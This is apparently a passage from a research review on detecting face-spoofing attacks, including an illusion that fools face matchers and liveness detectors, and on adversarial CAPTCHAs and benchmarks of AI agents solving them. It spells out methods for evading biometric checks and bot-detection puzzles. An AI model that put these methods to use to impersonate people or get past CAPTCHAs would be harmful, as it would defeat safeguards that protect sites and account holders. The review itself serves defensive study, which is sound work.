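The evaluation covered only software that examines finished images or videos. It left out depth and infrared sensors, checks that prompt the user, and injection attacks.

### One detector for physical and digital attacks

Developers have usually built separate detectors for fakes held up to a camera and for manipulated image files. In *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2021) sorted attacks into adversarial perturbations, digital manipulation and physical spoofs. They found that the best defences were nearly perfect within one category but did not generalise well across all three. Two competitions have since tested whether a single model can detect all these attacks.

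Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge*, report the first challenge, which used videos of 1,800 people. In one part, the training data included every type of attack. In another, teams trained on digital attacks and were tested on physical ones, and in a third they did the reverse. The winning team prepared for attack types missing from the training data by adding screen-like ripples and face-blending traces to its training pictures. The table shows five of the 13 finalists.

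| Place | Attacks accepted | Genuine faces rejected | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93% | 3.75% | 2.34% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 6.47% | 3.44% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 34.01% | 17.13% |
| 7 | 0.50% | 53.89% | 27.20% |
| 13 | 80.00% | 24.21% | 52.10% |

The fifth and seventh teams accepted fewer attacks than the winner, but only because they rejected a third and a half of genuine faces, respectively. The seventh team's scores separated attacks from genuine faces well, rating a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine face about 98% of the time. But its threshold came from an earlier set of images and was wrong for the test. Several voice-spoofing detectors in ASVspoof 5 failed for the same reason.

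*Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2024), which introduced the data, reports that networks designed for a single kind of attack did worse on unseen kinds than ordinary image classifiers did, because they had overfitted to the attacks they were trained on.

The 2025 competition was larger, with 2,875 people and 54 types of attack. *UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports average errors from 0.144% for the winner to 32.81% for the last of 12 finalists. Five teams were below 5%, although they had to train mostly on simple attacks and were tested on more advanced ones.

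These low averages could hide a weakness against physical attacks, which made up only about 8% of the fake videos in the full collection. If the test had the same mix, a detector that accepted every physical attack but made no other mistakes would have had an average error of about 4%, enough for fifth place. The winner's error is too low for it to have accepted every physical attack, but the errors lower in the ranking are harder to interpret.

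The fourth-placed team's result shows the difficulty. Balykin, Polevoda and colleagues (2025), in *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, paired each attack in the training data with the most similar genuine face and discarded attacks that had no close match. This removed all 231 images of printed photographs, screens and cut-outs, yet the team still reached an average error of 2.10%. Either what the model learned from digital fakes also worked on physical ones, or the physical ones had little effect on the score. The method was also sensitive to the similarity required for a pair. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 increased the validation error from 1.08% to 5.94%.

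The third-placed team's 0.53% is weaker evidence of how a working login system would perform. The team started from 13 known genuine faces, looked at how the unlabelled test images clustered around them, and marked the 100 nearest as genuine. A login system has to judge each visitor on arrival, without a batch of other visitors for comparison.

Unfamiliar digital attacks also remain hard to detect. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) describes a single network that matches faces and detects spoofs. Its accuracy averaged 72.36% on a type of deepfake that was not in its training data.

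Both competitions included adversarial perturbations, as digitally altered images that were never shown to a camera. The physical attacks in the 2025 collection were prints, replays, cut-outs and masks. A high score is therefore some evidence that a detector would catch a perturbed image that an attacker injected, but not that it would catch a person wearing an adversarial pattern.

### The Ghost Attack

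In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tested an altered face on a matcher, a liveness detector and a morph detector. A morph blends two people's faces into one picture so that it may match both, and a morph detector looks for traces of the blending. The attack adapts a nineteenth-century stage illusion. It uses a reflection to make one person's face appear over another's before the light reaches the camera, and it requires no knowledge of the target system.

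The study used 100 identities, 8,482 video frames and five open-source face matchers. At a false match rate of 5%, the frames matched the following people.

| Matcher | Person underneath | Projected person | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| buffalo_l | 61.9% | 9.30% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 59.5% | 8.35% | 0% |
| ArcFace | 57.0% | 6.73% | 25.34% |
| VGG-Face | 55.6% | 6.07% | 20.35% |
| MagFace | 37.3% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

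Fitzsimmons and Czajka's most prominent result is a 32.75% impostor acceptance rate for ArcFace, but most of those matches were to a third person not in the picture. The threshold accepted one stranger in 20, so an ordinary face compared with about 100 records could match several by chance. A bank's one-to-one check would be at risk only from matches to the projected person, which occurred in at most 9.30% of frames. At a false match rate of 1%, still 100 times NIST's limit, that maximum fell to 7.26%, and ArcFace no longer matched the projected person at all.

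The illusion was better at evasion. Without it, four of the matchers always recognised the person underneath, and MagFace did so about 85% of the time. With it, they failed to recognise the person in 38% to 63% of frames. The videos varied the strength of the illusion from none to full, so these averages may understate its effect at full strength.

An attacker also gets to try more than one frame. At the 1% false match rate, buffalo_l accepted at least one frame in 27 of the 100 attack videos, and AdaFace did so in 22. All of those matches were to the projected person. The per-frame rates therefore greatly understate how easily an attacker can fool a system that accepts a user as soon as any frame passes. Requiring agreement across many frames should help.

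The liveness results are the weakest part of the study. With the illusion at full strength, the three detectors accepted 94.50%, 89.25% and 79.50% of attack frames, compared with 94.25%, 95.00% and 89.75% of frames without it. The illusion therefore made almost no difference to the first detector and made the other two slightly less likely to accept a frame.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka made the frames without the illusion by filming photographs on a laptop screen instead of living people, which is itself a presentation attack. They had trained two of the detectors on collections that include screen replays, but those detectors still accepted about nine in ten of the screen images. The researchers filmed a screen because it was easier to reproduce, and argue that using living subjects would not have changed their conclusions. The results don't support that argument, because they show only that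 these detectors failed to notice a screen. The study also left out cameras that measure depth directly, which record a flat image and a real face very differently.

The four morph detectors missed 16%, 20%, 51% and 61% of attack frames at a threshold that rejected 3% of genuine faces. Two of them had caught every ordinary digital morph at the same threshold, so the illusion differed from those morphs in some way. The other two caught the illusion more often than they caught ordinary morphs. Fitzsimmons and Czajka trained all four themselves because they could not obtain the public benchmarks they had requested, so stronger detectors might do better.

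### An input that passes every check

A face system with several checks admits a visitor only if the same input passes every check. Its security therefore depends on how many attacks pass all of them, which cannot be calculated from each check's separate error rate.

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts against three checks, each of which accepts 10% of them. If the checks make unrelated mistakes, only about one attempt passes all three, since 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If they all make the same mistakes, 100 attempts pass. An attacker who finds one input that passes all three checks, and can reproduce it, no longer faces those odds. The odds also don't apply to a live person with an altered face. The liveness check accepts them because they are alive, so any protection has to come from the matcher.

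Fitzsimmons and Czajka say their attack breaks all three components simultaneously, but they report results for each component separately, not the share of frames that passed all three. For the projected person, that share cannot exceed 9.30%, the share accepted by the most easily fooled matcher. If the checks' mistakes were unrelated, multiplying the published rates would give between about 1% and 5%, depending on the detectors. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the same frames may be easy or hard for every check.

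Adding a check can only shrink the set of inputs that get through. An attacker facing only a matcher can hold up a photograph of the victim. A good spoof detector rules this out and forces the attacker to alter a live face, which was much less reliable in earlier experiments. Fooling one check can also make it harder to pass another. In ASVspoof 5, the filter that reduced a spoof detector to guessing also made the fake voice a weaker match for the account holder's. Two of the three liveness detectors in the Ghost Attack study likewise accepted fewer frames when the illusion was present.

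A check adds more when it examines something the other checks don't. Several programs that analyse the same colour image can miss the same attacks, whereas a pattern designed for colour cameras may not affect a depth or infrared sensor. In NIST's evaluation, the combined detectors all used the same images and still did better together, but nobody had designed those attacks to defeat the combination.

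Extra checks can also reject more genuine users. Two checks that each reject 1% of them will together reject between 1% and 2%, and an operator who loosens the thresholds to compensate gives up some of the protection. To tell whether the trade is worthwhile, testers have to run the same attacks through the whole system and count how many are accepted, as in the ISO/IEC standard's impostor measure.

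## How do CAPTCHA designers turn perturbations against bots?

In laboratory tests, perturbed CAPTCHAs have cut automated solvers' success on text puzzles from around 90% to almost zero, although some solvers regained part of that success by cleaning up the images or retraining. Other designs include a wrong answer that bots tend to choose, so a visitor's mistake helps show whether they are a person.

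### Missing the answer or taking the bait

Write x for the puzzle, d for the designer's change, y for the right answer and f for the bot's solver. The designer can aim for either of two results:

Evasion: f(x + d) ≠ y.

Induction: f(x + d) = b, where b is a wrong answer that the designer picked in advance.

In both cases, people must still answer y. Either error stops a bot that has only one attempt, but because people get puzzles wrong too, the two errors differ in how strongly a wrong answer indicates a bot.

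Suppose 900 people and 100 bots attempt an evasion puzzle, and 10% of the people and 95% of the bots fail. The site sees 90 people and 95 bots fail, so it can't tell from a failure alone whether a visitor is a bot. Suppose the puzzle also contains a bait answer that 70% of bots and only 1% of people choose. Of the 79 visitors who choose it, 70 (89%) are bots. The site can block those visitors with some confidence and give everyone else another try.

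This problem led Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionCAPTCHA*, to build a puzzle around bait. In their earlier tests of ordinary CAPTCHAs on 23 people and two AI models, the people often made the same mistakes as the models.

### Why heavier distortion stopped working

Early solvers had to split a word into letters before they could recognise any of them, so designers could defeat these solvers by crowding and warping the letters. Neural networks learn to read warped letters from examples, which anyone can collect from a site that shows its puzzles to the public. Based on the figures from Google's 2014 experiment, a site that relied on the most distorted puzzles would have turned away two people in three and admitted almost every bot that used similar software.

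Designers therefore turned to perturbations, which leave an image readable. An early example was DeepCAPTCHA, from 2017. According to Xu and colleagues, its generator altered a picture until a standard noise filter could no longer undo the effect, and the user then had to find other pictures of the same kind of object.

In *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019), Shi, Xu and colleagues allowed a CAPTCHA's perturbation to be as visible as users would tolerate, and noted that larger perturbations are also quicker to compute. They had no measure of this tolerance, so they set the level from experience and preliminary tests.

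A designer can misjudge that level. Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 scheme that blurred each image before perturbing it, so that further smoothing by a bot would destroy the letters. People also found the resulting images relatively hard to read.

### Perturbations that survive a clean-up

Shi and colleagues built a system called aCAPTCHA to test these ideas. It included eight new methods for generating perturbed puzzles, nine solvers, and ten standard image-processing techniques, nine of which were filters.

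The researchers began with puzzles made of four handwritten digits. LeNet, a small neural network trained on 50,000 ordinary puzzles, solved 95.87% of them. When the researchers perturbed the puzzles with existing methods, its success rate dropped to 0%. But cleaning the images restored it to as much as 94.15%, which left the perturbations almost useless.

Perturbations are easy to remove from text puzzles because only the shapes of the characters matter. A bot can discard colour, shading and background, which removes much of the perturbation. Photographs carry more information, so a bot that discards as much may no longer recognise the object.

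For text, aCAPTCHA therefore treats the image as a sum of waves. Slow waves of brightness give a character its general shape, and rapid ones form its edges. aCAPTCHA alters only the rapid waves. Each alteration spreads across the whole image and changes the characters' edges in a way that filters cannot undo.

The five text solvers read between 83.81% and 96.45% of ordinary CAPTCHAs but at most 0.01% of the perturbed ones. After the images were filtered to remove the perturbations, the two older types of solver still solved none. The three neural networks solved 11.66%, 28.88% and 38.52%, each with the combination of filter and perturbation that gave its highest score.

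Three of the networks recognised between 51.69% and 63.80% of ordinary photographs. Each recognised none of the photographs perturbed against it, and at most 26.2% of those perturbed against another network. Filters made little difference.

The researchers also tested LeNet with training or input processing meant to resist perturbations. The ranges in the table cover the four new ways of perturbing text.

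| Solver's preparation | Ordinary puzzles | Perturbed puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.87% | 0% |
| Distillation (training on another network's softened answers) | 94.36% | 4.96–6.77% |
| A different encoding of pixel values | 92.39% | 7.68–12.19% |
| Training on puzzles perturbed against other networks | 96.95% | 21.26–28.40% |
| The same, including the network the designer used | 97.12% | 39.35–48.61% |

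Shi and colleagues conclude that the puzzles resist the best available defences and argue that a real bot operator would struggle to find out which network and method the designer used. But the solver succeeded 28.40% of the time without knowing the designer's network, and a bot can try again. If attempts are independent, a bot with that success rate gets through within five attempts about 81% of the time. The design slows such a bot, but a site would also have to limit attempts.

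Designers can also lower a solver's success rate by lengthening the code. A solver that reads each character correctly half the time solves a four-character puzzle 6.25% of the time and a six-character one about 1.6% of the time. Errors compound for people too. In the aCAPTCHA user test, success on perturbed text fell from 88.0% with four characters to 82.2% with six.

### Solvers the designer has never seen

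Perturbed CAPTCHAs have to fool networks other than the one they were designed against. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tested this by using three standard methods to perturb characters against one network, then giving the characters to five others. Those networks still read between 18% and 70% of the characters.

Their own design has two stages. It first mixes pixels from the right character with some from a wrong one, so that people see a clear letter with traces of another, and places the result on a varied background. It then computes a perturbation that still works when the image is slightly shifted or resized, which makes the perturbation depend less on the details of one network. Each pixel's brightness can change by up to a tenth of the full range, or about 25 steps out of 255. The five other networks read only 2% to 8% of the resulting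 characters.

Shao and colleagues report that solvers would succeed less than once in a million attempts. This is true of every solver on six-character puzzles, but several exceed that rate on four-character puzzles. The highest is AlexNet, an older network, at about 24 in a million. Shao and colleagues appear to have calculated the rates for whole puzzles by multiplying the rates for single characters, since the figures agree. This assumes that a solver's mistakes on different characters are unrelated, but an easy background could make every character in a puzzle easier to read.

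Solvers trained on perturbed images did better. The best read 17.71% of the characters, which by the same multiplication means solving about one four-character puzzle in 1,000. That rate is still low, but it is hundreds of times higher than the advertised one.

Shao and colleagues also considered an operator who pays people to label the site's own puzzles. They trained six networks on 1,000 labelled examples, then changed the backgrounds. On the new backgrounds, the networks read between 2% and 11% of characters on average. This suggests that a site can hinder a retrained solver by changing its puzzles' backgrounds, but it doesn't show how well the solver would do before the change or after training on many more examples.

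A live site can also use bots' answers to improve its perturbations. *Text Captcha Is Dead?* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2020) reports a large-scale commercial deployment of one such system, advCAPTCHA. As Xu and colleagues describe it, advCAPTCHA trains a substitute for the unknown solver and perturbs puzzles to fool the substitute. It then uses the real solver's answers to those puzzles to make the substitute more like that solver, and repeats the process.

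Unlike an altered photograph posted online, a CAPTCHA only has to work until the visitor answers, and the site can change the next one. But the bot operator can adapt too. Shao and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, reported that solvers still read more than 30% of the advCAPTCHA puzzles. The two designs were tested against different solvers, so their rates are not directly comparable.

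These systems are designed to let people through, so none of them stops operators who pay people to solve the puzzles. Shi and colleagues acknowledged this limitation for aCAPTCHA in 2019.

### Pictures that attract bots

*Capture the Bot* (Hitaj, Hitaj and colleagues, 2020) presents CAPTURE, a scheme that uses evasion and induction in the same puzzle. The user sees a grid of pictures and has to select, for example, all those that show a flagpole. Some of the pictures carry a patch that looks like a small printed sticker. The patches make networks label real flagpoles as cameras or hammers, and the other patched pictures as flagpoles, so a bot tends to miss the right pictures and click the wrong ones.

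The scheme also uses unrecognisable images, which look like abstract patterns to people but networks confidently classify as a particular object. A person looking for theatre curtains has no reason to click a picture of stripes that a network classifies as curtains, so a visitor who does is probably a bot.

To test transfer, the researchers made 1,200 unrecognisable images to fool five of six well-known networks at a time and tried each image on the sixth. About 70% of them fooled the sixth network, which classified them with more than 95% confidence. One sample puzzle has two such images among its nine pictures. If a bot's errors on the two were unrelated, it would avoid both only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because a network that resists one such image is likely to resist another.

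Patches transferred better but had to be large. They fooled the unseen networks almost every time when they were about 60% as wide and high as the picture, or 36% of its area. Hitaj and colleagues tested decoys and patches one at a time, so the experiment does not show how often a bot would solve a whole grid. They also note that a bot could filter out the strange-looking images, then classify the rest. They propose perturbing the ordinary pictures as well, which would make the two kinds harder to separate.

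IllusionCAPTCHA, by Ding and colleagues, tries to lure general AI models that read images and text into wrong answers. An image generator blends a hidden picture or word, such as a famous landmark, into a different scene, such as a forest. People tend to notice the hidden shape, while models tend to describe the scene. The generator makes 50 versions of each image, and the system keeps the one least similar to the original by an automatic measure.

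The user then chooses among four descriptions. One names the hidden content, and the other three describe the forest scene, some at length because language models tend to favour long, detailed answers. Asking for the "true and detailed" answer hints to people that something is hidden and encourages models to choose a detailed description of the scene.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 30 of these images. Neither model identified the hidden content in any of them, even when told to reason step by step. When given the four options, both models chose the planned bait every time, including on a second attempt.

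Zero successes on only 30 images is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. A bot that picked one of four answers at random would pass a quarter of the time, so the scheme's security depends on the perturbations steering bots to a wrong answer. The site could reduce the chance of a lucky guess by asking several questions. Both models are also old, so current ones might not make the same mistake.

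In a separate test with 23 people, 20 passed on the first attempt, two on the second and one after more than three. Participants failed mainly because they recognised a television character but didn't know its name. Ding and colleagues suggest using everyday subjects such as fruit and landscapes, since what people recognise depends on their age and country.

The comparison with ordinary CAPTCHAs is less reliable. Only 30% of participants in the IllusionCAPTCHA study solved the ordinary picture puzzles on the first attempt, whereas people in the aCAPTCHA study solved 80% of theirs. The ordinary puzzles in the IllusionCAPTCHA study may have been unusually hard, or its questionnaire, which allowed one minute per puzzle, may have made them harder than they would be on a website.

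### Confusing AI models that browse the web

Some bots are now AI agents, programs that use a general model to look at a web page and decide what to click. In November 2025, Hoscilowicz and Janicki proposed in *Adversarial Confusion Attack* that websites embed images that leave such a model unable to understand the page. This is a kind of evasion because it aims to stop the model from recognizing what is there, whatever the model then outputs.

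A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The researchers measured its uncertainty with entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the 50 most likely candidates and p is the probability of each. H is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, about 3.9, when all 50 are equally likely. The method adjusts the pixels to raise the average entropy of four small open models, whose inner workings the researchers knew.

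The baseline was the model's entropy on the original screenshot or on a version with random noise, whichever was higher. Unlimited changes to the whole image raised entropy to about five times this baseline on average. On a model not used to calculate the changes, the highest average was 1.65 times the baseline. Changes too small to see raised entropy to 2.3 times the baseline on the models used to calculate them and had almost no effect on others.

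They then asked commercial models to describe the images that they had altered without limit.

| Model | Response |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, o3 and GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Confident descriptions of things that were not there |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | The same |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Refusal, on the grounds that the image was an attempt to get around its safety rules |
| Gemini 3.0 (Google) | Described the image as static or noise |

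GPT-5.1, for example, described a football match. Grok 4's refusal could be as useful to a website as a false description, since either might stop an agent.

These results are weak evidence for a working CAPTCHA. When the changes cover the full page and have no limit, people may be unable to read it either, and the researchers counted Gemini 3.0's description of noise as correct. The version meant for websites changes only a square covering about 9% of the page, leaving the rest readable. Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested this square only on the four open models used to design it, where it raised entropy to about three times the baseline. Invisible changes did not mislead any commercial model.

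Unlike a puzzle, the square also gives people nothing to solve, so even if it could disrupt an agent, the site would still need another way to decide which visitors to admit. The researchers asked for only one description of each image, so it is unknown whether the square can disrupt an agent during a task with many steps.

### What the changes cost users

The user tests found high success rates for perturbed puzzles, though most had no unaltered puzzles for comparison.

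| Design | Participants | Success, ordinary | Success, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| aCAPTCHA, four characters | 125 | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| aCAPTCHA, six characters | 125 | 87.2% | 82.2% |
| aCAPTCHA, photographs | 125 | 80.0% | 79.2–81.6% |
| CAPTURE, unrecognisable images | 113 | Not tested | 96.5% |
| CAPTURE, patches | 113 | Not tested | 86% |
| CAPTURE, both | 113 | Not tested | 92.3% |
| Robust Text CAPTCHAs | Paid online workers, 400 puzzles | Not tested | 91.25% |

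The aCAPTCHA perturbation lowered people's success rate on text puzzles from 92.8% to 88.0%. On a site that shows a million four-character puzzles a day, that would mean 48,000 more failures. The true drop may be larger, because every volunteer solved the ordinary puzzles first and could have improved with practice. Shi and colleagues suggest practice as one reason people solved perturbed photographs faster than ordinary ones, averaging 11.5 to 15.3 seconds compared with 19.7.

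Decoys can be easier for people than noise. Participants in the CAPTURE study said the strange decoy images helped because they could quickly rule them out. The patches were harder, probably because they cover part of the picture. The patch size that works best against bots covers more than a third of it. Designers therefore face much the same trade-off as with distortion, though most people still succeed.

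The participants were also mostly young. Of the 125 aCAPTCHA volunteers, 116 were 30 or under and none was over 60. Of the 113 people who tried CAPTURE, four were over 60. None of the user tests in the table reports separate results for people with impaired sight, who would probably find extra visual noise harder to ignore. The confusion that Hoscilowicz and Janicki intend for bots would also affect blind people who rely on an AI model to describe web pages.

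Sites usually offer an audio puzzle to people who cannot see the picture. Bots can request the audio too, so perturbing the pictures protects a site only if the audio is just as hard for software. Shao and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Kevin Bock and others used Google's speech recognition to solve its audio challenges with more than 85% accuracy.

Adding random noise to the audio has the same flaw as distorting text. Xu and colleagues explain that speech recognisers can handle a little noise, but adding a lot makes the audio too hard for people to understand. A perturbation designed against the recogniser could avoid this problem. Xu and colleagues describe a method by Qin and colleagues that hides the perturbation beneath louder sounds at nearby frequencies, where people don't notice it. It misled the speech recogniser Lingvo in every test on audio files, and more than half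 the time when the sound was played through a loudspeaker. A CAPTCHA could use the file version, since the site sends the audio directly to the visitor's device.

That experiment attacked a speech recogniser and did not test a CAPTCHA. A designer would have to show that the perturbation transfers to recognisers other than Lingvo and survives processing by the bot. The designer would also need to run tests with people who have both impaired sight and impaired hearing, who may be unable to solve either version.

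Sites can make these problems worse by treating failure as proof that a visitor is a bot. Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 scheme that first shows an ordinary puzzle and judges the visitor by speed and accuracy. If the result is unclear, it shows a perturbed puzzle and classifies anyone who fails as a bot. A person with poor sight is more likely to be slow on the ordinary puzzle and then to fail the perturbed one. Bait answers are fairer because a site can block only the visitors who choose the planned wrong answer, but a person who cannot make out the hidden picture in an illusion will see only the forest and may choose the bait too.

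## Do perturbed CAPTCHAs still tell people from AI agents?

Perturbation can still stop a bot that relies on a classifier the designer can copy. It does much less against general AI models, which now drive web-browsing agents, and a bot it has stopped can recover by retraining. Designers are therefore turning to puzzles that require interaction as well as recognition. In the best results from 2026, people solved nearly all of these puzzles and AI agents solved few, but no published CAPTCHA benchmark appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026.

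### Twelve months of perturbations against one bot

Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, tested whether pictures perturbed to fool one classifier also fool a vision-language model that a bot could use, a general model that takes images and text and answers in text. The pictures showed 13 kinds of object, such as buses and crosswalks. The perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the share of pictures that each model identified correctly.

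| Model | Ordinary pictures | Perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 83.1% | 0% |
| Vision-language model | 78.7% | 75.0% |
| Classifier, retrained on the other model's labels | 73.1% | 65.0% |

The designer had computed the perturbation using only the classifier, and the vision-language model lost less than four percentage points of accuracy, so it could still label the perturbed pictures. Retraining the classifier on those labels brought its accuracy back to 65%, but made it ten points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

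These figures are for single pictures, and small drops in accuracy compound across a grid of nine. If the vision-language model had to name all nine correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would solve 11.6% of ordinary grids (0.787⁹) and 7.5% of perturbed ones (0.75⁹), a drop of about a third. Its real success rates would probably be higher, because a bot looking for bicycles can mistake a bus for a car and still solve the grid.

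Salman and Bicakci then simulated a year in which the designer computed new perturbations every month against an up-to-date copy of the bot's classifier. Each round lowered the bot's accuracy on the perturbed pictures, in some months almost to zero, but retraining the classifier brought accuracy back to an average of 60% to 64%. When the copy was almost identical to the classifier, the bot's accuracy before retraining averaged 28%, compared with 53% to 59% when the copy was less exact.

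How long a new perturbation helps the site therefore depends on how quickly the bot retrains. A bot that needed a day to recover would work at its recovered level for most of the month. Changing the pictures more often helps only if the site changes them faster than the bot adapts.

The defence might do better than it did in this test. The simulated designer did not know that the bot had a vision-language model and never tried to mislead that model. A perturbation that misled both models would also remove the bot's source of correct labels. The perturbation tested was also too small for most people to notice, and a CAPTCHA designer could use a larger one.

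### Misleading models that the designer cannot inspect

A CAPTCHA designer who wants to mislead a commercial vision-language model has to rely on perturbations that transfer from other models. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) names CAPTCHAs as one use for such perturbations and measures how well they work and what they cost.

In each trial, the researchers altered one photograph so that several openly available image networks would represent it much like a second photograph. They then asked a model that had not been used to make the alteration to caption both. A trial succeeded if the two captions had a similarity of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an induction attack because it aims to produce a particular wrong answer. The table gives the success rates of the strongest version on three commercial models. The first two columns use one photograph collection,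 split by whether the researchers had used those kinds of object to develop the method.

| Model | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object | Another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 36.8% | 37.6% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 72.1% | 70.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 50.7% | 47.0% | 36.1% |

The perturbations misled Claude Opus 5.5 about twice as often as they did GPT-6.1 Sol. A site cannot tell which model a visiting bot runs, so it has to plan for the model its perturbations mislead least often. It also has to retest after each new model release, because the rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

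Even a rate of 36.8% could be useful in a puzzle with several altered pictures, where one mistake may be enough to fail. With four pictures and independent mistakes, the chance of at least one would be 84% (1 − 0.632⁴). The mistakes are probably related, so the true figure would be lower. But a designer who needs only a wrong answer, whatever it is, should succeed more often than these figures suggest, because the trials counted only captions that resembled the chosen photograph.

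A busy site needs a new perturbation for every picture it shows, so the computation each one takes matters. The usual methods refine each perturbation over hundreds of steps, and every step runs the picture through several networks. Shahgir and colleagues instead trained a small network on 50,400 pairs of photographs to produce a perturbation in a few passes. On six openly available models, it succeeded 54.9% of the time on average. One of the usual methods succeeded 48.5% of the time and needed about 100 times as much computation, and the best of them reached 61.6%. The best method reached 63.4% in 50 steps when it started from the small network's perturbation, more than it had achieved in 300 steps from a random start.

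The success rate of the perturbations that take little compute fell to 42.8% on pictures of new kinds of object and 20.7% on pictures from another collection. This may be less of a problem for a CAPTCHA designer, who knows in advance which kinds of object the puzzles will show.

All these figures come from tests that let each pixel value change by up to 16 steps, four times the limit in Salman and Bicakci's test. When Shahgir and colleagues halved the limit to eight steps, the best of the usual methods fell from 61.6% to 22.5% on the openly available models. Perturbations strong enough to mislead unfamiliar models are therefore likely to be visible. The tests also used ordinary photographs, so a designer would still have to show that the method works on CAPTCHAs and that people can solve the altered versions.

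### From recognising to operating

Perturbation protects a CAPTCHA only if the hard part is recognising something. Many newer CAPTCHAs ask the visitor to slide, rotate or rearrange pieces, so a bot has to find the right place on the page, act on it precisely and keep track of what has changed.

In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model separately for each of 20 CAPTCHA tasks and compared it with people. The table shows eight of the tasks.

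| Task | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing pictures from a grid of nine | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Reading a distorted word | 98.5% | 84.0% |
| Answering a commonsense question | 97.0% | 86.0% |
| Clicking letters in order | 92.5% | 98.0% |
| Aligning layers with sliders | 55.0% | 72.0% |
| Sliding a block into a gap | 36.0% | 74.0% |
| Rotating a picture upright | 28.0% | 76.0% |
| Swapping tiles to restore a picture | 1.5% | 80.5% |

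The model beat people on seven of the 20 tasks, mostly simple recognition and text questions. People did better on the other 13, including all three that involved sliding or rotating, though they still failed about one in four attempts at these.

Agents have since become much better at operating puzzles. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on ten families of CAPTCHA in their benchmark *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification). Each agent worked on a simulated web page, seeing the result of each action, until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or steps. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of the puzzles on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%.

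Claude Opus 4.6 aligned sliders correctly 98.25% of the time. A year earlier, the model that Wu and colleagues trained managed 36% on sliding blocks, but the two benchmarks used different puzzles, so the comparison is rough. Agents running on any of the four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved every distorted-text puzzle. The hardest puzzles required clicking icons in a given order, and the best score on them was 55.5%.

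Song and colleagues also made five of the families harder, for example by requiring more precise alignment. On those five, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 98% to 62%, and GPT-5.4 from about 79% to 37%. The researchers report no results for people on any of the puzzles, so the harder versions might stop many human visitors as well.

*Broken Gates* (2026), a study of bot defences that websites already use, found that some AI agents often passed picture grids and puzzles of low to medium difficulty, while others located the puzzle but could not solve it. The makers of some successful agents had added a CAPTCHA-solving feature, so testing only a general model can underestimate the agents a site will face. Agents that fail today may also improve, since researchers now build large datasets, such as *CaptchaArena* (2026), to train agents on interactive puzzles.

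### Puzzles designed around what agents do badly

In early 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that leading agents solved 80% to 90% of puzzles in which the user swaps two cells to complete a line on a bingo card. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored 100% on a puzzle that asks the user to select an animal. The researchers attribute these scores to the way such puzzles divide into short steps, each of which an agent can check before taking the next.

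They designed 27 families of puzzles that are harder to divide in this way. A visitor may have to combine information shown at different moments, count objects that partly hide one another, remember something no longer visible, or drag a piece to an exact position. For 25 of the families, a program generates new puzzles and their answers, so a bot cannot memorise a fixed set.

The puzzles in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use motion instead. Each is a three-second video of dots in which a word, an object or a person performing an action becomes visible only because its dots move differently from the dots around it. A single frame shows little or nothing. The visitor chooses among six answers.

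For *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected pictures whose subject can be recognized only from the whole image, such as an animal made of scattered black patches or a word hidden in a landscape. They turned some of the pictures into a small trial CAPTCHA with 16 challenges, in which the visitor has to select exactly the right set of images. IllusionCAPTCHA is also based on hidden pictures of this kind.

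| Puzzles | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 27 interactive families | 98.8% | 5.9% (best agent) |
| Moving dots | 99.6% | 16.8% (best agent) |
| Hidden or fragmented subjects | 66.1% | 20.8% (average of three models) |

The best agent on the moving dots did no better than random guessing among six answers, which would get a bot past one puzzle 16.7% of the time. If a site required three correct answers in a row, a guessing bot would pass about 0.5% of the time, and people would pass about 98.8% of the time if their mistakes on each puzzle were independent.

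People also find the hidden pictures hard. The main study had only seven participants, who identified 66.43% of a sample, while 11 models averaged 18.68% on the full set. At those rates, a site that rejected everyone who failed once would turn away a third of its human visitors. Allowing three attempts would admit about 96% of people but also nearly half of the bots, again assuming unrelated mistakes. The models scored 78.39% on ordinary photographs of animals, so most of the difficulty came from how the pictures hid their subjects.

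Liu and colleagues kept a family of puzzles only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. This makes the agents' low scores less surprising, since at least one model was bound to do badly. But models from other companies also did badly, so the low scores were not due only to one model's weaknesses.

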